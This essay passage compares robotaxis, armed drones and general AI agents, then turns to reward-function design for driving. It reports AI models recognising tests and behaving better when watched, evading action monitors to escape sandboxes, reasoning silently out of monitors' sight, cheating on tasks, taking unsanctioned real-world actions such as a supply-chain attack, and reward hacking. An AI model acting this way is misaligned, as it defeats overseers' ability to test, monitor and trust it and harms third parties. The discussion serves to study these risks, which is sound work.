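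These arguments show what would be useful to an AI that consistently pursues one goal, but not how strongly any particular model pursues anything. A model trained on human text may behave more like a collection of habits. Still, *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that a model that appeared cooperative in testing could gather credentials and resist shutdown once in use. Both would be instrumental goals in Bostrom's sense.

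### Errors that nobody can undo

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the most pessimistic argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that developers can test alignment methods only on AI too weak to overpower humanity, but must then rely on those methods for AI that could. If the methods fail on the stronger AI, nobody will be left to correct them. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach for repairs after launch. They also expect training to produce goals only loosely related to the ones it rewards. Evolution, for instance, gave people a taste for sugar because it provided energy, and people later invented sweeteners with no calories. They conclude that the world should stop developing AI that could overpower humanity.

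After a robotaxi kills or injures someone, its maker, the regulator and the courts can still take the fleet off the road and change the software, even though they can't undo the harm. The disagreement about general AI is largely about whether people will still be able to repair its failures after they happen.

The argument from the first critical attempt depends on a sharp step from AI that can't overpower people to AI that can. If abilities rise gradually and different AI systems have different strengths, some failures should come while they are still survivable. Those failures would help only if people drew the right lesson from them and the stronger systems failed in similar ways. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, makes a related distinction by considering reversible and irreversible threats separately. It concludes that catastrophic harm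 from either is likely to be mitigated when the misalignment is already known or appears only in certain contexts. One limitation the company lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

### A robotaxi, an armed drone and a general agent

The table compares a robotaxi, an armed drone that can choose its own targets, and a general agent (a general AI model that carries out long tasks on a computer).

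| | Robotaxi | Armed drone | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of actions | Steering, accelerating, braking, stopping | Flying, tracking, firing | Almost anything a person can do on a computer, including writing code and spending money |
| Length of plans | Seconds for a manoeuvre, up to hours for a trip | Minutes to hours | Hours to days, and getting longer |
| Ground truth | Plentiful, because recordings show what happened next | Patchy, because the identity of the dead may stay unknown | Good for code and mathematics, poor for strategy and advice |
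| Knowledge of its overseers | Almost none | Almost none beyond their commands | Extensive, since its training text describes developers and their tests |
| Reversibility of failure | Deaths are permanent, but the company can repair the fleet | Deaths are permanent, and a strike could widen a war | Usually reversible now, perhaps not if a future agent escaped control |
| Who can judge the output | Passengers, other road users, regulators | Commanders and investigators, often in secret | Users or experts for many tasks, perhaps nobody for the hardest |

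General AI agents differ most from drones and self-driving cars in what they know about their overseers. The seriousness of the harm doesn't set them apart, because armed drones also have permanent consequences and poor ground truth. An armed drone can kill the wrong people because its software confused a farmer with a soldier, or because it carried out a commander's terrible order exactly. It can fail in either way without knowing anything about the people who tested it. By 2026, researchers could measure some of the effects of this knowledge in general agents.

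### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that people are testing it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests leading models before release. It also studies monitors, programs (often AI models themselves) that review an agent's actions and written reasoning so they can stop the agent before it does harm. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected.

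凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, gives the main figures. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. That doesn't mean it concluded that it was, and a sensible person given an odd task might wonder too. Google's Gemini 4 Argon went further and wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once researchers told them they were being monitored.

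AISI also tested whether models could evade a monitor that checked their actions but not their reasoning. It asked each model to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what software can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards turned off, but it still refused to try in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of the runs there. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

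Reading a model's reasoning helps only if the model has to write it down. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was on problems that would take the student about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving content out of their reasoning when researchers ask them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

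### How recognising a test changes behaviour

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November alongside Fable 5.2, which it describes as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Before the release, it audited the model in many invented situations. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these numbers and objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether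 the awareness improved or worsened behaviour, or by how much.

In a small outside experiment, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tempted models to cheat on a task. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days, and because such tests are expensive, peralice tried only one change to the prompt, the most informative one from an earlier post, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere. Still, the result is close to what Christiano described, a model that behaves better when it has reason to think people are measuring its behaviour.

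Anthropic had found a similar effect by a different method in an earlier model, Opus 4.6. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the company's finding that suppressing one internal representation of being tested moderately increased misaligned behaviour. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a model's remarks about tests, because the researchers changed the model's awareness directly and observed the result.

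A model can also behave worse because it recognises a test, or wrongly believes it is in one. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it attempted a supply-chain attack, slipping malicious code into software that other people use.

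Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. A model can come to believe that nothing in a test is real when that belief is convenient, so it would be a mistake to dismiss bad behaviour because the model believed this.

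### Whether deception is an engineering problem

Some of the 2026 results support Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard deception as an engineering problem. Anthropic's investigators looked inside the model and found awareness of being tested, including awareness it had not put into words. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. In an earlier study, AISI tested four leading models as coding assistants inside an AI lab and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a long and often critical review, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 is low.

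These results show that models can behave differently when they are being tested and can sometimes evade monitors, but they are much weaker evidence that any model has a lasting goal of its own. AISI's researchers asked the models to break out of the sandbox, and Fable 5.2 was taking shortcuts on a task. None of the results involves a model that hid a long-term goal until it was strong enough to act on it, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

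Large searches for misbehaviour have also worked, though not at the first attempt. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of these cases and missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of AI-assisted detection, but it relies on one Claude model to report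 honestly on others.

Engineering a car is easier in one important respect, because its brakes work the same whether or not they are being tested. A model that recognises tests can change the results developers use to decide whether a fix has worked. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it didn't think its tests could provide much evidence about alignment without substantial further experiments. OpenAI has also written that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. It is reasonable to describe work on deception as engineering, but that gives little reason to expect deception to be as manageable as phantom braking.

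XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found newer models better behaved than Mythos 5, but disagree about whether training had improved the models or the models had recognised the test. Regulators could settle a similar question about Volkswagen's cars by testing them on an ordinary road. To do the same for a general model, researchers need a situation that the model believes is real but in which it can do no harm. This is difficult because models are getting harder to fool as they improve.

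## The case that work on narrow systems helps with general AI

People who work only on self-driving cars won't learn how to convince a general model that a test is real, because that problem doesn't arise with cars. Casper accepts that general AI raises some problems of its own, but he thinks researchers who worry about it should engage much more with AI that already affects people, including self-driving cars, weapons, search engines and recommender systems (which pick what to show people next).

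One of his reasons is that harms short of extinction matter. Anyone who cares about health or poverty should also care whether a drone injures a child. A reader replied that these harms are still less important than extinction. Either way, this reason doesn't address whether work on drones helps with general AI.

Casper finds it very hard to imagine society handling today's AI well without developing tools and rules it could reuse when the stakes are higher. Safe driving requires robust software that detects when something is abnormal. A good recommender system has to infer what people truly want, which may differ from what they click on. Limiting the harm from AI weapons requires national and international law, and dealing with discriminatory AI requires legal definitions of harm and ways for victims to get redress. He adds that extensive rules of this kind would slow the release of risky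 systems.

An agency that has learned to license, inspect and stop robotaxis has staff, legal powers and experience that it could use on other AI, even if it has to write new rules. The existing rules would carry over less well. Christiano thought that rules for catastrophic AI would differ greatly from rules for autonomous weapons, and a minimum flying height for drones is no use for a chatbot.

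Casper also thinks this work would win allies. Many critics of research on extinction risk work on present harms, and he had met sympathetic researchers who felt dismissed by the field. Englander's experience, described in *On presenting the case for AI risk*, supports this view. He talks mostly to engineers who build military, space and public health systems. He starts with failures in current AI, such as specification gaming, and mentions catastrophe only at the end. He gets almost no pushback, and his listeners often raise the larger danger themselves. He calls this evidence anecdotal, and these engineers may be more receptive than other audiences because they already expect unreliable systems to be kept out of use.

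Surveys of the wider public support the same conclusion. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, while people become more concerned when messages stress nearby harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Road safety isn't among their examples, so it isn't clear that it would work as well. One reader of Casper's post also warned that gaining some allies can mean losing others, because many of the engineers who build AI see campaigners against present harms as scolds.

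### Would one tool find both kinds of fault?

In his exchange with Christiano, Casper argued that any misaligned model has a bug, meaning that some inputs or situations make it do something bad. A tool that is good at finding such bugs should work whether the cause is a hidden goal or a blind spot. He struggled to think of a tool that would find dangerous misalignment but miss other faults.

Another participant suggested a truthfulness detector, which checks whether a model's reports match the information it has. This would not have helped the drone that hit the telephone wire, because the drone had no information about the wire. The same is true of a car that crashes because its perception is weak.

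The participant had in mind a method that Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2022. They trained a small program, called a probe, on a language model's internal activity. The probe looks at the activity for a statement and for its negation, and gives each a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second stops the probe from assigning 50% to everything. Training the probe doesn't require labels showing which statements are true, which would be useful to the owners of the diamond vault.

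Casper replied that detecting deception was only one application of the method. The formula supports him, because it doesn't refer to truth, and any feature that flips between the two halves of a pair would satisfy it. An engineer might use something similar to search a driving network for a feature that flips between the same crossing with and without a pedestrian. This generality is a weakness when the goal is to detect truthfulness, because the probe may find a different feature.

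Casper and the other participant came to agree that research that improves this kind of probing in general would help with cars, while research that adds constraints specific to truthfulness would help much less. The other participant wasn't sure which was the better way to reduce the risk of extinction. Casper still wanted researchers to stress the links to applications. He also conceded a point to a reader of his post who thought that problems such as detecting deception needed a distinct field. Casper explained that by "separate" he had meant "disjoint", and that he pictured the two kinds of work as overlapping circles.

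Few people deny that the problems of aligning narrow systems and general AI overlap, but they disagree about how much. Casper's argument from bugs doesn't settle this, because engineers can know that a bad input exists without being able to produce it. They can test a car by putting an articulated bus in front of it, but the input that matters for a general model may be convincing evidence that nobody is watching, which could be much harder to produce.

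### One agenda for cars and superintelligence

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity, published an open letter on AI that collected over 8,000 signatures. The physicist Max Tegmark circulated it to find common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people who thought the press was treating their field unfairly. Etzioni, who was in the second group, signed it.

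*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) sets out the research that the 2015 open letter on AI supported. Its short-term questions include whether autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law and who should be liable when a self-driving car crashes. Russell and his coauthors write that if such cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the US, the makers might get 20,000 lawsuits rather than thanks. The short-term and long-term sections cover the same four technical problems: verification, validity, security and control.

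| Problem | In vehicles and other near-term systems | In very capable general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: does the system meet its formal requirements? | Proving properties of software, part by part | Proving properties of a system that rewrites itself, perhaps many times |
| Validity: are those requirements the right ones? | Choosing simple rules for a car's critical decisions | Learning people's values, because nobody can write them all out |
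| Security: can anyone manipulate it? | Keeping out hackers | Also containing a system that may attack from inside |
| Control: can people correct it once it is running? | Handing over between the car and its driver | Building systems that don't try to avoid shutdown |

The strongest link between the columns is that safety proofs have the same limits for a car as for a superintelligence. A proof that a system is safe has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". A system with a flawless proof can still do harm if φ is false or if ψ is the wrong requirement. If the delivery drone's proof assumed that the camera detects every obstacle, the telephone wire would make φ false. The playground flight is a case of the wrong ψ. Russell and colleagues give another, a robot vacuum cleaner that must clean up as much dirt as possible, so it dumps its dirt and cleans it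 up again. No proof can rule out such a mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

The solutions have less in common. Russell and colleagues call automated vehicles a "test-bed" for ways of passing control between people and machines. That research has to deal with drivers who have stopped paying attention, and a better dashboard alarm would help with that. It would not help with the long-term problem, which is a system that has a reason to prevent people from taking control.

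### A cleaning robot's five problems

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, made the connection more practical. Christiano was one of the six authors, and Amodei later co-founded Anthropic. They thought that discussions of superintelligence could become needlessly speculative, and that researchers could study the same kinds of accident in existing machine learning. They illustrated five problems with an office cleaning robot:

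- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: it earns reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it should treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, but it can't ask people about every object.
- Safe exploration: it should experiment with mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
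- Distributional shift: cleaning methods that it learned on a factory floor do damage in an office.

Amodei and colleagues explain how a solution to the problem of side effects might carry over from one system to another. Designers could penalise a robot according to how far the world has moved from its starting state, but the robot would then also resist changes that people make. A better penalty compares the present state with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. Doing nothing can be dangerous, though, for a robot holding a heavy box or a drone whose rotors are keeping it in the air. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggest learning the penalty from many tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different goals, but neither should knock over the furniture, so what one learns about side effects could help the other.

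"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" notes that engineers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, overriding its learned policy. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, which is unlikely for an agent running a power grid. The example weakens the case that work on drones will yield general methods, because if a special rule is enough to keep a drone safe, its maker has little reason to pay for a general solution.

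*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares the list with real accidents. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its human operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers had a way to check on operators but rarely used it, and investigators faulted the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the car did not distinguish a white lorry from the sky. The driver could have braked, but he had come to rely on the system too much. Both cars had some human oversight, which failed because of how people used it. Raji and Dobbe conclude that researchers focus too much on the designer's control over the machine. Their cases suggest that some of the lessons from cars that transfer best to general AI may be about organisations, since an AI company can also build a monitor and then neglect its alerts.

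### Near-term and long-term research

By the late 2010s, many people described the field as two camps, which Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called presentists (focused on near-term AI) and futurists (focused on long-term AI). He thought it was more useful to distinguish people who develop AI for its intellectual interest from people who develop it to benefit society. He argued that the second group could work together, whether they worried about near-term or long-term AI, by changing the norms of their profession, supporting better policy and doing technical research to make any AI more beneficial. He advised them to emphasise near-term AI in many cases, because more researchers and officials were interested in it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, likewise argued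 that the two sets of issues are connected.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to the labels themselves, which they thought mixed up four separate questions:

- Capabilities: is the research about current AI or much more advanced AI?
- Impacts: is it about immediate effects or effects far in the future?
- Certainty: is the problem well understood or speculative?
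- Extremity: does the research cover harms of every size or only the largest?

People usually class autonomous weapons as a near-term issue. That is right about the capabilities involved, but a drone strike that widened a war could have extreme and lasting effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone also show how the labels "near-term" and "long-term" lead people to rebut claims their opponents didn't make. Etzioni, for example, answered Bostrom with a survey in which experts didn't expect superintelligence soon, although Bostrom's argument didn't depend on its coming soon. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, proposes dropping "long-term", since many leading experts now think the critical advances could come within the decade.

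In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Stix and Maas suggest that the camps seek an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal term for agreeing on what to do without agreeing on why. For instance, both camps could support compulsory reporting of serious AI accidents. This is a sensible way to make policy, but people can agree on a law without sharing any technical methods. Of these proposals, only Baum's technical research on "any AI" depends on methods that work for both narrow and general AI.

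### If advanced AI arrives as many services

Work on narrow systems would bear much more directly on general AI if general AI turned out to be a collection of such systems. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued that it could. Companies mostly supplied AI as services, such as translation and image recognition, and even a self-driving car contains services for perception, planning and guidance. Drexler argued that AI can also automate the tasks that make up AI research, one at a time. Developers can then produce new services faster, until together the services cover nearly everything people want done, without any single system having to be a general agent with plans of its own.

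Drexler used Bostrom's own premise to argue that this would be safer. If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, it can serve a bounded goal, such as translating one document with limited time and computing power. Acquiring resources or resisting shutdown would only get in the way of such a task. A translation system could know a lot about psychology and engineering and still use that knowledge only to translate. Drexler also separated development from use. A developer can gather experience from a whole fleet of cars, train a new version, test it at length and release it as a fixed product.

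In Drexler's picture, aligning advanced AI would largely mean specifying many bounded tasks well and checking how the services work together, which resembles what car and drone engineers already do. He thought some dangers would remain, since people could use the services to do harm or to build risky agents. He also wanted more research on when a collection of services might start to behave like an agent.

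Drexler expected general agents to offer "no compelling value" over services, but by 2026 the leading companies were selling general models that write code, solve mathematics problems and carry out long tasks. The models that AISI and Anthropic tested had broad knowledge, like Drexler's translator, and used some of it to reason about the tests. Some of his picture is still accurate, since developers release models in fixed versions and can restrict what each agent can access. But those restrictions now have to work against a system that can look for ways around them, so his argument supports narrow alignment less than it did in 2019.

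### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The two camps would find it harder to cooperate if attention to one problem came at the expense of the other. Häggström contrasts this possibility, in which the total amount of attention is fixed, with another in which alarm about extinction makes people take all of AI's effects more seriously.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Some participants read five news headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated various risks.

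The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which participants in every group considered more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

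This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people forget present harms. It provides little evidence about institutions, which have fixed budgets. A foundation that pays for research on superintelligence can't spend the same money on road safety. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Hoes and Gilardi also didn't test the reverse worry, that success with cars might make people complacent about general AI.

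### What would count as evidence

Researchers could test Casper's claim about tools by training a driving network with a blind spot for articulated buses and a language model with a hidden goal, then giving both to a team that knows about neither fault. If the same tools exposed both faults, Casper would be largely right, but if each fault required its own tools, Christiano would have the better case.

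A method that began in work on cars and spread to general AI supports this case only if researchers couldn't have found it as quickly by studying general models. A method that began in general AI and later improved cars shows that the fields are connected, but not that work on cars helps with general AI. In 2016 researchers had no general models to study, so robots and vehicles were reasonable stand-ins. Now they can experiment on general models directly, so the case for starting with a car is weaker.

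The view would be weakened if cars became safe mainly through detailed maps, extra sensors and limits on where they drive, because a general agent has no close equivalent of these. It would also be weakened if methods from cars worked on general models only until the models could detect that they were being tested. If governments regulate general AI with the permits, accident reports and powers of suspension they developed for vehicles, Casper will have been right about regulation, even if he was wrong about the technical methods.

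## Writing the goal as a score: reward functions for driving

Driving is a good test of whether people can state a narrow goal well, because the setting is bounded, most adults recognise good driving, and researchers have been writing reward functions for it for years. Training searches for the behaviour with the highest average return (the sum of the rewards over a whole drive), so a designer has to consider how the rewards and penalties add up. Suppose a car gains 1 point for every second it keeps moving and loses 20 for running a red light. If the light stays red for 30 seconds, a car that runs it ends up 10 points ahead of a car that waits, even though both numbers look sensible.

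A full score for driving would also have to cover fuel, wear, the law, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. Knox and colleagues tried to write out three parts of such a score and had trouble with each. Penalties for breaking the law include fines, time in court and prison, and there is no obvious way to convert between them. A car can frighten passengers by braking later than they would, even if they are never in danger. Points for progress could simply be proportional to the distance covered, but then a taxi service that always drops people halfway would score the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, which Knox and colleagues would much rather use.

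### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for finding common faults in a reward function. Failing any of the first four shows that the reward function is flawed, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | What the designer asks | Example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Does the score reward a style of driving as well as results? | Points for staying in the centre of the lane |
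| 2. Preferences | Does the score rank drives as people would? | A drive that ends in a crash should score below staying parked |
| 3. Risk | At what crash rate does driving score the same as staying parked? | One crash per 15 km would be far too many |
| 4. Loopholes | Can the car earn points by behaving badly? | Driving in circles to collect points for progress |
| 5. Missing outcomes | Does the score leave out something people care about? | No term for comfort, so the car accelerates harshly |
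| 6. Double counting | Do two terms measure the same thing? | A collision penalty and a repair bill both count damage to the car |
| 7. Trial and error | Did the designer adjust the score until one learning program did well? | Raising the reward for speed because the car kept stopping |
| 8. Incomplete description | Did the designer write down the whole problem? | A paper that omits what ends a drive |

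The 2025 paper *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* develops the second check into a measure of how closely a reward function's preferences match a person's. The measure is only as reliable as the preferences people give, which may not reflect what they believe.

### The price of a crash

The second and third checks need only arithmetic. For example, suppose a car earns 100 points for completing a 10 km trip. If it crashes halfway, it earns 50 points for the distance covered, minus a penalty C. If it stays parked, it earns 0.

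At C = 10, the trip that ends in a crash scores 40, which is higher than the score for staying parked. Nearly everyone would disagree with that ranking. Any penalty below 50 produces the same ranking.

At C = 150, the crash trip scores −100, so the three outcomes are in the right order. The third check asks how many crashes the car could have before it would do better to stay parked. If a fraction p of trips succeed and the rest end in a crash, driving and staying parked have the same average score when

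0 = p × 100 + (1 − p) × (50 − C)

For C = 150 this gives p = 1/2, or one completed trip for every crash. The car drives 10 km on a completed trip and 5 km on one that ends in a crash, so driving scores the same as staying parked at one crash per 15 km. If the car crashes less often than that, driving scores higher.

For other penalties above 50, the equation gives (C − 50)/100 completed trips per crash. Adding the half trip before the crash and multiplying by 10 km gives

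km per crash = 10 × [(C − 50)/100 + 1/2] = C/10

The car earns 10 points per kilometre, so it needs C/10 kilometres to offset the crash penalty C. To move the break-even point to one crash per 500,000 km, the designer must set C at 5,000,000, or 50,000 times the reward for a completed trip.

### What the 2021 survey found

Knox and colleagues applied their checks to 19 papers in which researchers trained driving software with rewards. They examined ten in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its problem, so they usually wrote to the researchers. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the scores for crashing halfway and for staying parked.

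Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher score. In one, the car earned up to about 5 points for each tenth of a second of driving and lost 10 for a collision, so it could make up for a crash in about a fifth of a second. Another of the seven was for a racing video game, so the standards of real roads don't apply to it.

The other two had the right order, but their break-even points were still very low. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk US drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying the risk for that age group by 37. Under even the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving was still worthwhile at about 2,000 times that rate.

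The survey covered published research, so it isn't evidence about the private reward functions of companies such as Waymo. A break-even point also doesn't predict how often a car will crash. Under all these scores, a car scores higher by avoiding a crash if it loses little progress by doing so. The low penalty matters when safety and progress conflict, as in thick fog, when the right decision may be not to set off.

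### Why designers keep the penalty small

Setting C at 5,000,000 can train a car to stay parked, because a car that is just starting to learn crashes constantly. If it crashes once per kilometre, each kilometre earns 10 points and loses 5,000,000, while staying parked loses none. A parked car gathers no driving experience, so it may never become good enough for driving to score better than parking.

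Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but don't think it justifies a small penalty. A penalty that paralyses a beginner might be right for a skilled driver, and a crash does the same harm in either case. They suggest starting with software that already drives reasonably well. Another option is to start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves, so that the car finishes its training on the score the designer wants.

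They also suggest measuring everything in money, so that designers don't have to invent weights for unlike things. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If the score counted only deaths and the value of trips, and trips were worth $2 per kilometre, a robotaxi would break even at one death per 5.8 million km. People might find that rate far too lenient, but they could see it and argue about it, which is hard to do with a penalty of 10 points.

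### Shaping and circling

The small penalties were often combined with reward shaping, which adds rewards or penalties to encourage behaviour that designers expect to help. Knox and colleagues found clear shaping in 13 of the 19 papers and arguable cases in two more. Researchers had penalised cars for changing lanes, leaving the centre of the lane or having the turn signal on. Such rules of thumb are often right, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the papers with shaping in detail. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward, so it was hard to tell how much harm the shaping did.

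Shaping can be safe. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add hints without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and rewards only changes in potential:

shaping reward = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next situation, and γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If γ = 1 and the potential is minus the number of kilometres left to drive, a car gains 1 point when it gets one kilometre closer and loses it again if it goes back. The designer also sets the potential to zero at the end of the drive, however it ends, so every drive that starts 10 km from its destination collects exactly 10 points of shaping. Adding the same amount to every return doesn't change their order, but the early points help the car find its way.

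If a reward function gives points for getting closer to the destination but takes none away for moving farther from it, a car can earn points forever by driving in a circle, since half of each lap brings it closer. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle, which rode in circles around its starting point. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that many driving rewards still measured progress by speed or distance travelled, so a car could earn points while heading the wrong way.

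Rewards for progress can also make a crash look better than patience. If waiting costs 1 point per second and a collision costs 10, a car stuck behind a broken-down lorry does better to hit it than to wait 11 seconds. Abouelazm and colleagues describe this conflict too. They also found nine publications with no term for comfort, and many with a single flat penalty for any collision, so that a scrape in a car park costs as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some researchers instead used

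collision reward = −x × (v² + 0.5)

where v is the car's speed and x is a weight. A crash at 10 metres per second then costs 67 times as much as one at 1 metre per second.

### Scores made by trial and error

Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes like the bicycle's in the driving papers. They suspect that designers had noticed any such behaviour and adjusted the score until it went away. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the score in response to the behaviour they saw. This method removes the faults a designer sees, but the designer sees only what one learning program does in the situations it meets.

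In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched as 30 people with training in reinforcement learning designed rewards for a simple game. The game is played on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The player should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Each participant chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, along with a learning algorithm and its settings.

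One participant gave the player +1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 for being both. The participant considered thirst worse than hunger, so they chose +0.3 for being only hungry and −0.35 for being only thirsty. Each number is reasonable on its own, but the best strategy under this score is to stand by the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 points a step and never eating.

Most participants (83%) rated the states one at a time like this, and only 30% mentioned how rewards would accumulate. 53% submitted a score that encoded the wrong task in at least some layouts of the grid. Many of these scores worked when the food and water were close together but failed when they were in opposite corners. A driving score can similarly work on the streets where its designer tested it and fail elsewhere. Nearly all participants (97%) used shaping, although every available algorithm could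 learn from the plain score.

Booth and colleagues also found that people overfit their scores, tuning them to one learning algorithm at the expense of others. Of the 22 participants they could assess, 15 had tried and rejected a score that did much better than their final choice with at least one standard algorithm. One participant's score led to a total of 232,055 successful steps with one algorithm and 107 with another. A company that tunes its reward function and later upgrades its learning software may therefore have to redo the tuning.

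The study used a single toy game, its sessions lasted an hour, and most participants were students. Professional teams have much more time and can test more carefully. But the participants had only four numbers to choose and knew exactly what counted as success, and neither is true for teams writing reward functions for driving.

Language models can now do the trial and error. In one common method, the model writes several reward functions as code, trains a system on each, keeps the most successful and revises it. In one run with a robot arm that had to press a button, the eight reward functions in the first round produced success rates from 0% to 89%. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such methods on simulated robots. For humanoid robots, 9 of 67 trained policies earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but human raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally.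 The researchers then wrote simple programs that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these scored about as well. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

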